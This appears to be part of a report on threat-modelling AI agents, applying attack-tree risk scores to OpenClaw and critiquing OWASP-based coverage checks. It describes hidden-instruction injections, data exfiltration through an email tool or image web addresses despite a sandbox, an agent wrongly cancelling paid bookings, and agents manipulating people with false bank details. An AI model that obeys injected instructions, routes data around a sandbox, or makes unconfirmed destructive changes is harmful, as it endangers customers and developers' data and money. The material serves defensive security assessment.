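Van hamme and colleagues tried the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with one agent and many tools. They modelled a developer who runs a booking platform and lets the assistant answer customer emails, run commands and query the live database. They identified seven assets and nine harmful scenarios, eight of them high-impact, and examined three in detail.

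| Scenario | Risk by default | Risk with controls |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious customer steals other customers' data by email | 9 | 9 with commands in a sandbox without network access; 3 with approved email recipients and filtered links |
| A competitor's hidden instruction overloads the database | 9 | 3 with limits on queries and connections |
| The agent corrupts booking records by mistake | 6 | 3 with read-only database access |

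The sandbox result is the most useful. The sandbox stops the agent from sending data out with a command, but the agent can still send it through the email tool, which runs outside the sandbox. The agent can also put the data in the web address of an image, which the developer's chat app then loads automatically. A coverage check would count a document's recommendation of isolation but would not reveal either route.

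In the accidental scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent's database command doesn't filter for unpaid bookings, so it cancels paid ones too. Read-only access prevents this, but it also prevents the agent from doing what the developer asked. Van hamme and colleagues offer an alternative in which a person confirms each change before it becomes permanent.

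The scores are expert judgements about a modelled deployment, not measurements from attacks, and some depend on debatable ratings. The 6 for accidental corruption is based on the impact rating for a deliberate attack. The study's own impact table rates the accidental case as moderate, which would give a risk of 4 before the control and 2 after it. The fall from 9 to 3 for stolen customer data depends on every way of getting the data out requiring at least moderate skill. If any of them required little skill, the score would fall only to 6 under the published tables.

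For the invoice service, the worst harm is money reaching an attacker's account. The attacker has to get a false account number accepted and then get a transfer sent to it. If both steps are highly likely to succeed, the risk is 9. A transfer tool that pays only registered accounts could make the second step unlikely to succeed and reduce the risk to 3, even if forged invoices remained just as convincing.

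This is a simplified use of the method. Van hamme and colleagues tested the method only on a single agent and say it may need extensions for attacks that spread between agents. They also warn that its formula may underestimate the risk when several moderately likely routes interact.

MATRA doesn't specify which document the company should read or when each measure is due. Its trees can also have the same gaps as the catalogues they draw on. The two methods work well in sequence. The company can first build attack trees for the worst harms to identify and weight the threats, then use the coverage check to find advice on those threats and the phase in which to act on it.

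### Signs of a bad check

A control's heading can match a threat that its measures don't address. OWASP's catalogue has a step called "Identify AI-Induced Human Manipulation", but its two measures check for changes in an agent's goals, not what the agent tells a person, so an employee could still see false bank details. A more relevant measure, flagging responses that improperly influence people's decisions, appears in a different playbook, on manipulation of the agent's reasoning. A scorer who relied on headings would credit the wrong measures and miss the relevant one.

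*The four OWASP documents are not independent of one another.* OWASP's multi-agent guide builds on the *Agentic AI* catalogue, and its first guide for builders complements the catalogue. OWASP also synchronised version 1.1 of the catalogue with its Top 10. If all four recommend checking memory entries, that is closer to one opinion than four. The agencies also refer readers to OWASP, so the two documents in this check are not fully independent either.

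Averaging the scores makes the problem worse. For memory poisoning at the design stage, the agencies' guidance scores 2 and OWASP's scores 3, for an average of 2.5. Adding two derivative documents that each score 3 would raise the average to 2.75 without adding any new advice. Using the highest score in each cell avoids this, as long as nobody treats the number of agreeing documents as extra evidence.

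The combined total is 100%, but neither document has a direct measure in design or development against a valid message from a compromised agent, the most expensive threat on the list. A manager who saw only the total might approve the service. The report to that manager should therefore show, next to the total, the worst threat without a 3, its possible loss and the phases concerned: "100% covered; no direct measure before operation against a compromised agent, possible loss €100,000".
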